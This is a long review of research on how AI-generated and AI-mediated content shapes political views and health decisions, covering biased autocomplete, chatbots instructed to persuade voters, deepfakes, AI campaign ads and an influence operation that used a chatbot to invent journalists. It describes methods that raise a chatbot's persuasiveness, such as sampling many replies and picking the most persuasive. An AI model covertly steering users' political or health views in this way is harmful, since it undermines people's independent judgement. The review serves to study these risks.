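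A March 2026 follow-up in *Science Advances* extended the finding to more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people, in which participants who saw biased suggestions moved toward the AI's position. According to Scientific American, even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted, and telling participants about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

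That last result contrasts with the experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent halved its effect. Composing a paragraph may distract writers from thinking of objections, as the tasks in some older forewarning studies did. A general warning about bias may also be too vague to help someone judge a half-finished sentence, whereas the chatbot experiment's disclosure stated which side the chatbot would take.

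The effect in the 2023 experiment was about 0.2 SD, close to that of the search summaries, and the conditions were similar. The researchers chose the subject, the AI text addressed it directly, and participants gave their opinions in the same sitting. The assistants were also far more one-sided than ordinary ones, since 86% of the full sentences the 2023 assistant suggested took the intended side. Most everyday writing assistants mainly finish routine phrases in emails, so their effect on people's politics depends on how often people use them to write about politics and whether the suggestions then lean one way.

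## AI answers and conversations people seek out

A voter who asks a chatbot what a ballot measure would do can question the answer. If she objects that the measure would raise her rent, the chatbot can respond, which a leaflet can't do. It can keep supplying facts for as long as she keeps asking, and typing replies keeps her attention on the subject. A conversation might therefore change her view more than a page of AI-written text making the same case.

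*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this idea, three experiments with 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and rated it again. Some read a 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of having a conversation. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its written messages did, or 41% more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved people about 7 points and the conversations about 10.

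The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while reading 200 words takes about one minute, so the gain could come from having more to read rather than from having objections answered. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive AI messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

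### Facts and volume

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight persuasion strategies. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's opinion and reasons for it, added only about 0.4 points.

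Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect, whereas the researchers estimate that ten times more computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points. They also raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by having it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one it predicted would persuade most.

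Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same fact-based instruction to newer systems. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT models considerably less persuasive.

Automated checks, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the British conversations as accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

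### Chatbots against expert persuaders

People can also argue with facts, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The strongest were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Many returned for a second round after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also tested an AI that had to match the debaters by writing short replies and waiting about a minute and a half before sending each one.

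| Persuader | Words per reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | about 5 | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to human speed | 55 | about 12 | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 294 | about 37 | 13 to 14 |

(The debaters' claim counts follow from a reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching.)

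People exchanged as many turns with the slowed AI as with the unlimited one, so the unlimited AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to the number of claims. But the slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters despite making more than twice as many claims, so the number of claims can't explain everything.

Most of the effect faded. In the earlier British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the expert comparison again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in October could therefore still influence a November election, but one in January probably would not.

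### Candidates, advertisements and petitions

Opinions about candidates tend to be firmer than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the 2024 American presidential race, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, models moved opposing voters about 10 points. The researchers also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

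According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Disclosing a chatbot's aim roughly halved its effect in the British experiment on labels, so people who didn't expect persuasion might have changed their views more.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a chatbot conversation and by 13.5 after the video. But the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take more than two minutes to read, so the comparison does not show that chatbots persuade more per minute. A campaign can also show a video to people who never asked for it, whereas a conversation requires someone willing to reply.

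Conversations can also lead people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

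### Paid participants and real seekers

Most of these participants were paid survey-takers. The researchers chose the subject and told the chatbot which side to take, so the experiments measured forced exposure, although the conversations had the same format as the ones people choose to have. In the 2025 British experiments, participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, yet they averaged seven. People often continue such conversations once they start, but the experiments can't show how many would have started one. When people used a chatbot for eight weeks for whatever they liked, they seldom discussed basic income.

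People who seek out a chatbot also usually talk to one that hasn't been told to persuade them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this situation by showing 304 Americans short AI answers to factual questions and AI comments on matters of opinion. Participants still didn't choose what they saw, because the researchers picked the questions and wrote the answers according to a plan. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved people along the belief scale, but led fewer people to switch sides. Participants quite often moved away from the AI's position, and many of those who did had misread which side it was on.

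People who seek out AI answers could be easier to persuade than paid study participants because they tend to ask about things they haven't decided. A reader makes this argument in a comment on *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and democracy. Suppose people give a new answer the same weight as each comparable argument they have already heard. Ruth rates a ballot measure at 50 out of 100, and a chatbot's answer would justify a rating of 80. If she has already heard one comparable argument, she moves to 65. If she has heard 19, she moves to 51.5.

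People who seek out AI answers have also chosen the source, so they may trust it, and they want an answer they can use. But in the experiments on slanted search answers, trust in AI did not consistently predict who was swayed.

People who look up politics are often more engaged than average and hold firmer views. They also steer their conversations with chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes an hours-long session in which Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, went through the races on his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson began with his own political beliefs and asked the chatbot to compare candidates against them. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behavior, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out points that favor a person's existing views, so that they "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

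An answer like that could make a person more likely to act on their position without changing it. The petition experiments are consistent with this, since the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An experiment that measured only which side people took would miss this effect.

Whether people who ask AI about an election already have an opinion probably depends on the contest. Most people who ask about a presidential candidate already have one, while someone who asks about a judge or a ballot measure may not have heard of it before. This suggests that each chosen exposure changes beliefs most on questions that get little news coverage. No experiment has yet tested this by comparing people who would have asked with people who would not.

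### How many people ask

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) is based on 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including academic research and help with government services. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up 0.01%, or about one in fifty of the election conversations. More often, people asked for information such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

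People ask more of these questions around elections. Free Systems compared American states that held primaries in May 2026 with states that voted later. It estimates that a primary raised the share of Claude conversations about politics by about 20%, while the share barely changed in the later states. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a much larger increase in November. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share.

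Most people still wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. If people are also easiest to persuade on less familiar questions, they rely on chatbots most where the answers could influence them most.

A topic can appear in a small share of conversations but involve a much larger share of users. If 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a week, and ten of those people ask about the election in one conversation each, the election appears in 0.5% of conversations although 10% of people asked about it. Anthropic's percentages also describe a small group. Surveys by Epoch AI, a research organization, suggest that about 4% of American adults use Claude in a given week.

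In a UK AI Security Institute study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain about the 2024 general election. They estimate that in the week before the vote, as many as 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their choice.

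### Searching to learn and searching to check

Luettgau and colleagues also ran experiments in which 2,858 people researched political issues, some with a chatbot and others by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount, so people who switched from a search engine to a chatbot would be no worse informed on these issues. The researchers assigned the issue and the tool, but participants decided what to ask or search for, so this exposure was closer to chosen exposure than the persuasive conversations were.

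Searching online can also make people more likely to believe false news articles, as it did across five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024). Participants judged whether articles were true, and some were encouraged to search online first. In the first experiment, searching raised the probability of rating a false or misleading article as true by 19%.

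Aslett and colleagues recorded some participants' search results and found the effect concentrated among those whose results came from low-quality sources. When a false story is new, reliable outlets may not have covered it yet, so a search turns up mostly sites that repeat it. People who searched for the article's headline were more likely to get results from low-quality sources.

Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' experiments researched political issues, on which plenty of reliable material usually exists, whereas those in Aslett and colleagues' experiments checked recent individual stories. A chatbot that searches the web could also find few reliable sources on such stories, and NPR reports that some voters use chatbots to verify viral claims.

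If Ruth doubts the clip of her governor and asks a chatbot about it within the hour, the chatbot may find her state's official voting hours, which would settle the matter. But it may find only accounts repeating the claim that polling places will close early. She would then have seen the claim once by chance and once because she asked, and might well believe it more than she did before checking.

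## AI-generated political material in feeds

Someone who never asks a chatbot about an election can still see AI-made political videos while scrolling. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Feeds could reach many more people, but it is hard to measure how much AI-made political material they show, because platforms let outside researchers see little of what appears in them and neither people nor software can always tell what AI has made.

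### How much of what people see is AI-generated

*Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the counts that six providers publish and gets about 6.2 billion AI-generated videos a year, most of them from xAI's Grok Imagine. This total doesn't measure how many of the videos people watch. Many probably stay private, and ranking algorithms determine which of the rest anyone sees.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* examined what TikTok shows a new user before it has learned their tastes. The company opened a new account and judged 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) to be "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI-generated material. On a new YouTube account the share was 21%. According to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, Kapwing sells video editing tools and so has a commercial interest in human-made content, and its reviewers decided by eye what counted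 as slop. The test covered one account in May 2026 and videos on every subject, so it provides little evidence about political material.

Academic researchers have studied narrower samples more carefully. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used fresh accounts in late August 2026 to collect 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for words linked to public affairs, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and for a few terms about AI itself, then examined a random 500 posts by hand. Of the 400 that came from the public-affairs searches, 43 (11%) were deepfakes, defined as realistic generated or manipulated images or video that a viewer could mistake for genuine. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million, because a few had very large audiences.

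The 11% could be too low or too high. The coders counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts they judged genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label. On the other hand, searches probably favor popular posts, and "war" may attract more fakes than most subjects. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates for whole platforms.

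Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives more weight to posts that more people saw. In October 2025, Science Feedback and its partners sampled posts about public-interest topics in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, and professional fact-checkers judged them. About 25% of the TikTok posts contained false or misleading information, and 24% of those used AI-generated images or video. Multiplying the two suggests that AI-made misinformation made up about 6% of TikTok posts on these topics. The same calculation gives about 2% for YouTube. Only 12% of all the misinformation concerned national politics, while 43% concerned health and 23% the war in Ukraine.

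A platform can have a high share of AI content without a high share of misinformation. Pangram, which makes AI detection software, estimated that 41% of long posts on LinkedIn showed signs of AI, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* Yet Science Feedback found no AI-made misinformation on LinkedIn. Pangram examined text while Science Feedback looked for AI images and video, but many LinkedIn users probably use AI to help them write about their jobs.

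Most posts in a feed aren't about politics. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) analyzed posts from 2012 to 2023 in a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. About 18% of the posts were political. Older users' pages and groups had more political posts than younger users', and political posts often appeared in groups devoted to something else. The study covers what these pages and groups posted, not what Facebook showed users, and such sources supplied only 30% to 40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022.

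If 18% of a feed were political and 11% of those posts were deepfakes, a person would see about two political deepfakes in every 100 posts. The two percentages come from different platforms, years and sampling methods, so the result is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

### Campaign videos and fabricated clips

Candidates make some of this material themselves. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-made. The paper's combined measure of AI use rose between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House.

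The share of campaign images flagged as AI-made, 6.1%, is a weak guide to how many actually were. The researchers tested their image detector, an OpenAI model, on 340 images from an earlier study, which had labeled half of them as AI-made. The detector missed about 56 of the 170 AI images and flagged about 18 of the other 170, a false alarm rate of roughly 10%. At that rate, it would have flagged 10% of campaign images even if no campaign had ever used AI, so false alarms must have been rarer on campaign images than in the test. They could still account for anything from a small part of the 6.1% to most of it. The rise over time is better evidence, because a detector with a steady error rate would not produce a rise on its own.

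Two of the researchers also checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no notice of AI use from the candidate or the platform in any of them. Some of the images may have been wrongly flagged and needed no notice.

In May 2026, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, a report by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads in the United States, counted 33 ads that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI. By early September, the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them. The October count was 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

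The project's staff found these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visual signs of AI. They miss ads with no visible trace of AI, so they treat their totals as minimums. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The spending is a poor guide to what people see in feeds, though, because Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the September total as television ad spending.

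Many of the ads are closer to cartoons than to forgeries. In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In one, PolitiFact reports, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past. An ad in another state showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Viewers can understand the point of these scenes without believing they happened, whereas the fake clip of Ruth's governor works only if she thinks it is a real recording.

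Some political uses of AI deceive nobody. The Knight First Amendment Institute reviewed 78 election deepfakes from 2024, including one in which a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of their own voice to speak to voters. At the other extreme, Rijsbosch and colleagues found fabricated war footage and deepfake segments hidden inside longer compilation videos. Viewers who recognize most of a compilation as real have little reason to doubt the rest.

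### Spam pages and influence operations

Spammers post political content because it attracts attention, which can bring in advertising money. Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible low-credibility channels on YouTube appeared to earn money from the platform, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. For the same number of followers, posts from low-credibility YouTube accounts drew about 11 times as many interactions as posts from high-credibility ones. Not all of these accounts use AI, but it appeals to spammers because they can produce posts cheaply and may earn money whether or not the posts are true. Spammers who only want views will promote whichever side is popular that day, so some of their influence on opinion may cancel out.

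In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped a covert influence operation in which Iranian operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write the articles, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that legitimate outlets had published some of the copy. Stories on a local news site reach readers who already trust it, whereas fake social media accounts start with no followers.

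The number of stories does not show how many people read them. A model provider can see what operatives ask its chatbot to write, but it usually can't see who reads the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and names state propaganda institutions among the actors. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so the document cannot show how common such operations are.

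People who read AI-generated political material may not believe it. Dash and colleagues showed participants posts from two real disinformation campaigns, either in their original wording or paraphrased by AI, and neither version significantly raised belief.

### AI images, corrections and warnings

A realistic picture can make a false story easier to believe. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 40 headlines, half of them true with real photographs and half invented with AI-generated images. Participants rated how realistic each image was and how strongly it supported the headline, then how much they believed the headline, all on scales from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 more points of belief, and each extra point of support with 0.29 more.

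These are associations, because the researchers did not assign people to see a more or less realistic version of the same image. Someone who already finds a story plausible may also find its picture more lifelike. No group rated the headlines without pictures before the corrections, so the experiment can't show how much an AI image adds to a headline. The exposure was forced, and the researchers avoided political and health topics so that earlier opinions would not affect the answers. A fake picture of a politician could have a smaller effect on people who already hold firm views.

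After participants read whether each headline was true or false, average belief in the false ones fell from 4.1 to 2.1. About half the belief remained, even though participants had just seen the word "FALSE" and researchers had asked them to use that information in their answers. In a feed, a correction may arrive days later or never. The corrections worked about equally well whatever the image looked like, so fact-checkers could concentrate on the most convincing fakes without making their corrections less effective.

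In the research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, including work by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), AI labels do not cancel the harmful influence of AI-generated content. Labels can also reduce belief in true claims that use AI images and increase belief in misleading AI posts that have no label, perhaps because people take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. That would be a serious problem on current platforms, since only 14 of the 43 deepfakes in the public-affairs sample had a platform label.

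The feelings a fake provokes can also persist after a viewer recognizes it as fake, according to researchers interviewed for Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026). Someone could accept that an embarrassing video of a candidate is false and still like the candidate a little less.

Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to find out whether a clip is real. Ahmed describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. The same chatbots consistently disputed false claims about elections. In a separate evaluation that Bode and Groome describe, chatbots and AI search summaries were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote. Ruth is therefore more likely to get an accurate answer if she asks a chatbot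 when her polling place closes than if she asks whether the governor's clip is fake.

### Comments seen by a million Facebook users

AI can write comments as easily as posts, and a few people's comments can affect how many others respond to a post. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested the effect of comments on Facebook with Color of Change, a racial justice organization. They first advertised its posts to about 135,000 users and collected the comments. They then showed some of the posts to about a million other people, who saw them with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. The users had not looked for the posts, so their exposure was incidental, and they did not know they were in an experiment. All the comments came from real users, so the evidence applies to AI comments only by analogy.

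Having any comments on a post raised total engagement by 13%. Opposing comments had the largest effects, raising reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks to the organization's website by 15% compared with no comments. Supportive comments made little difference. The increases were largest in conservative areas, where people had engaged least with the posts.

The Facebook experiment did not measure opinions, so Donati and Song ran an online survey with the same kinds of posts and comments. Opposing comments moved participants' attitudes in a less progressive direction and cut their donations to the organization by 7.2%, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. However, exposure in the survey was forced, and participants spent longer on posts that had comments.

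Few people on Facebook could have reacted the same way, because they had to open a post to see which side the comments took. Comments raised the share of users who opened the post from about 0.25% to about 0.3%. If the opposing comments cut donations by 7.2% among that 0.3%, donations across everyone shown the post would fall by about 0.02%. The posts were ads, though, and people may read the comments under a friend's post more often. In the survey, 86% of participants said they read comments on social media at least sometimes.

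Comments can also change who sees a post, because a feed that rewards engagement may show a post to more people when opponents argue underneath it. A campaign that floods a rival's posts with AI-written attacks might therefore give those posts a larger audience while making them less persuasive. Donati and Song limited the effect of comments on who saw each ad by paying for reach instead of engagement and showing each ad to a person only once.

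### Social media use and accuracy in two panels

If feeds filled with false posts made people much worse at judging facts, the heaviest social media users should become less accurate over time. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) tests this in two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each panel combined repeated surveys with online tracking data, which avoids relying on people's memory of what they used. The models separated differences between people from changes in the same person over time, which reduces the problem of self-selection.

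Garrett found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is consistent with the meta-analysis by Amsalem and Zoizner, which found no evidence of political learning in observational studies of social media. Garrett studied ordinary social media use, not exposure to AI content, and the panels covered events before AI-generated images and video became common. An average across users could also hide harm to a small group who see most of the false posts. The study measured factual accuracy, so it would not detect the effect of a post that made people dislike a candidate without misleading them.

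### Small effects and the exceptions

None of these studies measured people's beliefs after they came across an AI-made political post in a real feed, which is the case that matters most here, though each covers part of it.

| Research | Did AI make the content? | How people met it | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The images for false headlines | Forced exposure | Belief in headlines |
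| Dash and colleagues | Paraphrases of real posts | Forced exposure | Belief in political and COVID-19 claims |
| Donati and Song, on Facebook | No | Incidental exposure | Clicks, reactions, comments and shares |
| Donati and Song, survey | No | Forced exposure | Attitudes and donations |
| Garrett | Did not separate AI content | Ordinary use | Telling true claims from false ones |

Most people probably change their views very little after scrolling past one AI-generated political post. Few stop to read it, and those who do often agree with it already. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests that AI videos for a mayoral campaign spread mainly among online influencers who already supported the candidate. That could help a campaign raise money, but most of those viewers may live outside the city. Voters in national races also tend to have firm views. Even a conversation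 with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters only about 4 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale.

The midterm results are consistent with AI-generated ads having small effects, but they can't prove it. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026, won the Texas Senate race. The ads may still have lost him some votes, and nobody can observe the same race without them to check. Comparing candidates who used AI with those who did not would also be misleading, because campaigns that expect to lose may take more risks. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns produced more detectable AI content than incumbents' did.

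Small effects can decide a close local race. Suppose 60 votes separate two candidates for mayor and 3,000 voters see a fabricated clip of the leader. If 31 of them, about 1%, switch to the other candidate, the result changes. In a statewide race with a margin of 100,000 votes, if a million voters saw the clip, more than 5% of them would have to switch. Voters in the mayoral race may also know little about the candidates, so one clip could be much of what they have heard. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake ad for losing. The candidate could be wrong, since losing candidates have a reason to blame something other than themselves.

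A post can also make an issue seem more important without changing which side people take, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. In Srinivasan's experiment, an ad for gun control did this, but only among the third of people most willing to watch it. If the same holds for AI content, agenda-setting will be weaker among people who come across a post by chance than among those who want to see it.

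The broader concern is that people will stop trusting genuine material. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a particular candidate. Researchers quoted by Walker worry that people will dismiss real footage as fake. Suppose Ruth learns that the governor's clip was fake. The next day her county posts a real video saying that a flood has closed her polling place and she should vote at the library. She assumes this video is fake too, drives to the closed building and may not have time to vote. A survey about candidates would not detect this harm, because her opinions of them would not have changed.

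## AI-generated health material in feeds and searches

Health researchers have used large surveys to compare seeking health information with scanning, which means coming across it in ordinary life. In *Cancer information scanning and seeking in the general population*, Kelly, Hornik and colleagues (2010) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,489 Americans aged 40 to 70 about dieting, exercise, eating fruit and vegetables, and three screening tests (mammograms, colonoscopies and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer). On average, 62% of respondents had scanned information about each behavior and 28% had sought it. Seeking was associated with all six behaviors and scanning with three.

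Deliberately looking for health information therefore seems more effective than coming across it by chance, but less common. However, some people may search because they have already made a decision, such as someone who looks up what a mammogram involves after deciding to get one.

The same research group followed these adults for a year, which helps with this problem. The researchers accounted for what people were already doing at the first survey and for more than 40 other characteristics, such as education, health and smoking.

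| Behavior | Did scanning predict it a year later? |
|---|---|
| Exercise | Yes, more days a week |
| Fruit and vegetables | Yes, among people who already ate more of them |
| Mammogram | Yes, among women who were already up to date |
| PSA test | Only marginally, among men who had not reported one |
| Dieting to lose weight | No |
| Colonoscopy | No |

In the first survey, scanning was strongly linked to dieting and colonoscopy, but these links disappeared over time. The surveys of incidental political news similarly found large gaps at one moment and much smaller changes afterwards. Two of the three clear results concern people who already had the habit, so hearing about mammograms in passing may remind people more than it persuades them. The researchers saw substantial support for an effect of scanning on specific behaviors. That is reasonable for exercise, though people who intended to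 exercise more might also have noticed more articles about it.

*A meta-analytical review of the relationship, antecedents, and consequences of information seeking*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 21 samples or studies with 39,510 people, does not give seeking a clear advantage over scanning either. Both had similar links to attitudes and intentions, but only seeking was linked to how risky people thought a condition was and what they thought others did about it. These are also correlations, so they can't show how much either kind of exposure affects people.

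### A large trial without published results

The same group also ran an experiment on scanning. The University of Pennsylvania's *RCT to Examine the Effects of Scanning* (2013), a registry entry for a randomized controlled trial, describes a plan to email a monthly health newsletter to 15,824 Americans aged 50 to 70 for a year. Four of the five versions added articles on one subject (exercise, fruit and vegetables, mammograms or colorectal screening) to general health articles. The researchers planned to compare what participants reported doing by the end of the year.

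The trial finished in June 2011, but its registry entry contains no results. Hornik's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a November 2012 conference paper on the results among reports not published in other forms. Researchers often leave null results unpublished, but they leave other results unpublished too, so the lack of a published paper is weak evidence of what the trial found.

A study of clicks on newsletters sent under the same grant suggests that any effect would have been hard to detect. Each issue offered nine headlines, and over nine months 4,260 people clicked on at least one. About a quarter of them clicked in only one month, and 6% clicked every month. If all 15,824 participants received these newsletters, only 27% ever clicked, and the average participant clicked in about one month out of nine. Others may have learned something from the headlines without clicking. Headlines drew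 more clicks when they included instructions to do something helpful, used a moderate number of negative words, or appeared higher in the email.

### How health differs from politics

People usually have weaker loyalties about health than about politics. A voter may have supported one party for 30 years, but few people are as attached to their views on a supplement such as magnesium. Vaccines are an exception in the United States, where views on them now often follow party lines.

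*Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* tested how much reading articles about dietary supplements changes opinions of them. Researchers assigned 228 people in Romania, mostly students, to read one article a day for two weeks. None of the articles were AI-generated. Some participants read only favorable articles about supplements, some only critical ones and some a mixture, while a control group read about space exploration. Favorable articles raised attitudes by 0.30 SD and critical ones lowered them by 1.02 SD. The effect did not vary detectably with people's earlier attitudes or reading time.

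The 1.02 SD figure probably overstates the effect of the critical articles. At the end, people who had read them were only 0.32 SD less favorable than the control group. About a third of those who enrolled dropped out, and people who disliked the critical articles may have been more likely to leave. The mixed group became 0.50 SD less favorable, but because of a technical error, these participants always read a critical article the day before researchers measured their attitudes. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest influence of earlier attitudes.

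Health content also often has a commercial purpose, which is to promote a particular product. A video about supplements can link to a shop and lead to a sale within minutes, without having to influence a vote that may be months away as a political video does.

The largest difference may be that a health claim can become urgent. Suppose Ruth scrolls past a video in which a doctor says that a potassium supplement can replace blood pressure tablets. She takes those tablets, so she remembers the supplement's name and searches for it that evening. Her exposure began by chance but is now chosen. Consistent with this, people in the meta-analysis sought more information about issues that were personally relevant to them, but did not scan more.

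Unrequested messages can prompt health searches. In a randomized trial of online advertising, people who saw certain health-promoting messages after searching for weight-related terms were more likely to search later for ways to lose weight. These later searches help if the results are accurate. But a search for an obscure supplement may mainly bring up companies that sell it, just as searches about false news stories sometimes led people to low-quality sites that repeated them.

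### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The best evidence on health content in feeds concerns articles written by people. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. In its experiments, 18,725 people saw vaccine headlines and then reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. Seeing one false claim lowered that intention by about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers then predicted each link's effect using crowdsourced ratings and machine learning, and combined the predictions with Facebook's data on how many people had seen each link.

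Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view, but they received only 8.7 million views in the first three months of 2021, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. One *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated received nearly 55 million views. The story was accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor. Allen and colleagues estimate that unflagged but vaccine-skeptical links lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged links, a 46-fold difference.

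The 2.28-point estimate may be too high, because participants in the experiments had to look at the headlines, while Facebook users could scroll past them. If only one user in ten took in each headline, both totals would shrink, but the 46-fold ratio would stay about the same unless people paid much more attention to one kind of story than the other. The study also measured intentions, and some people who become less willing to get vaccinated still get vaccinated.

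Counting false posts can miss much of the harm from AI-generated health content. For example, an AI-written post could describe a real but very rare side effect without mentioning how rare it is, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in it.

### Fabricated doctors

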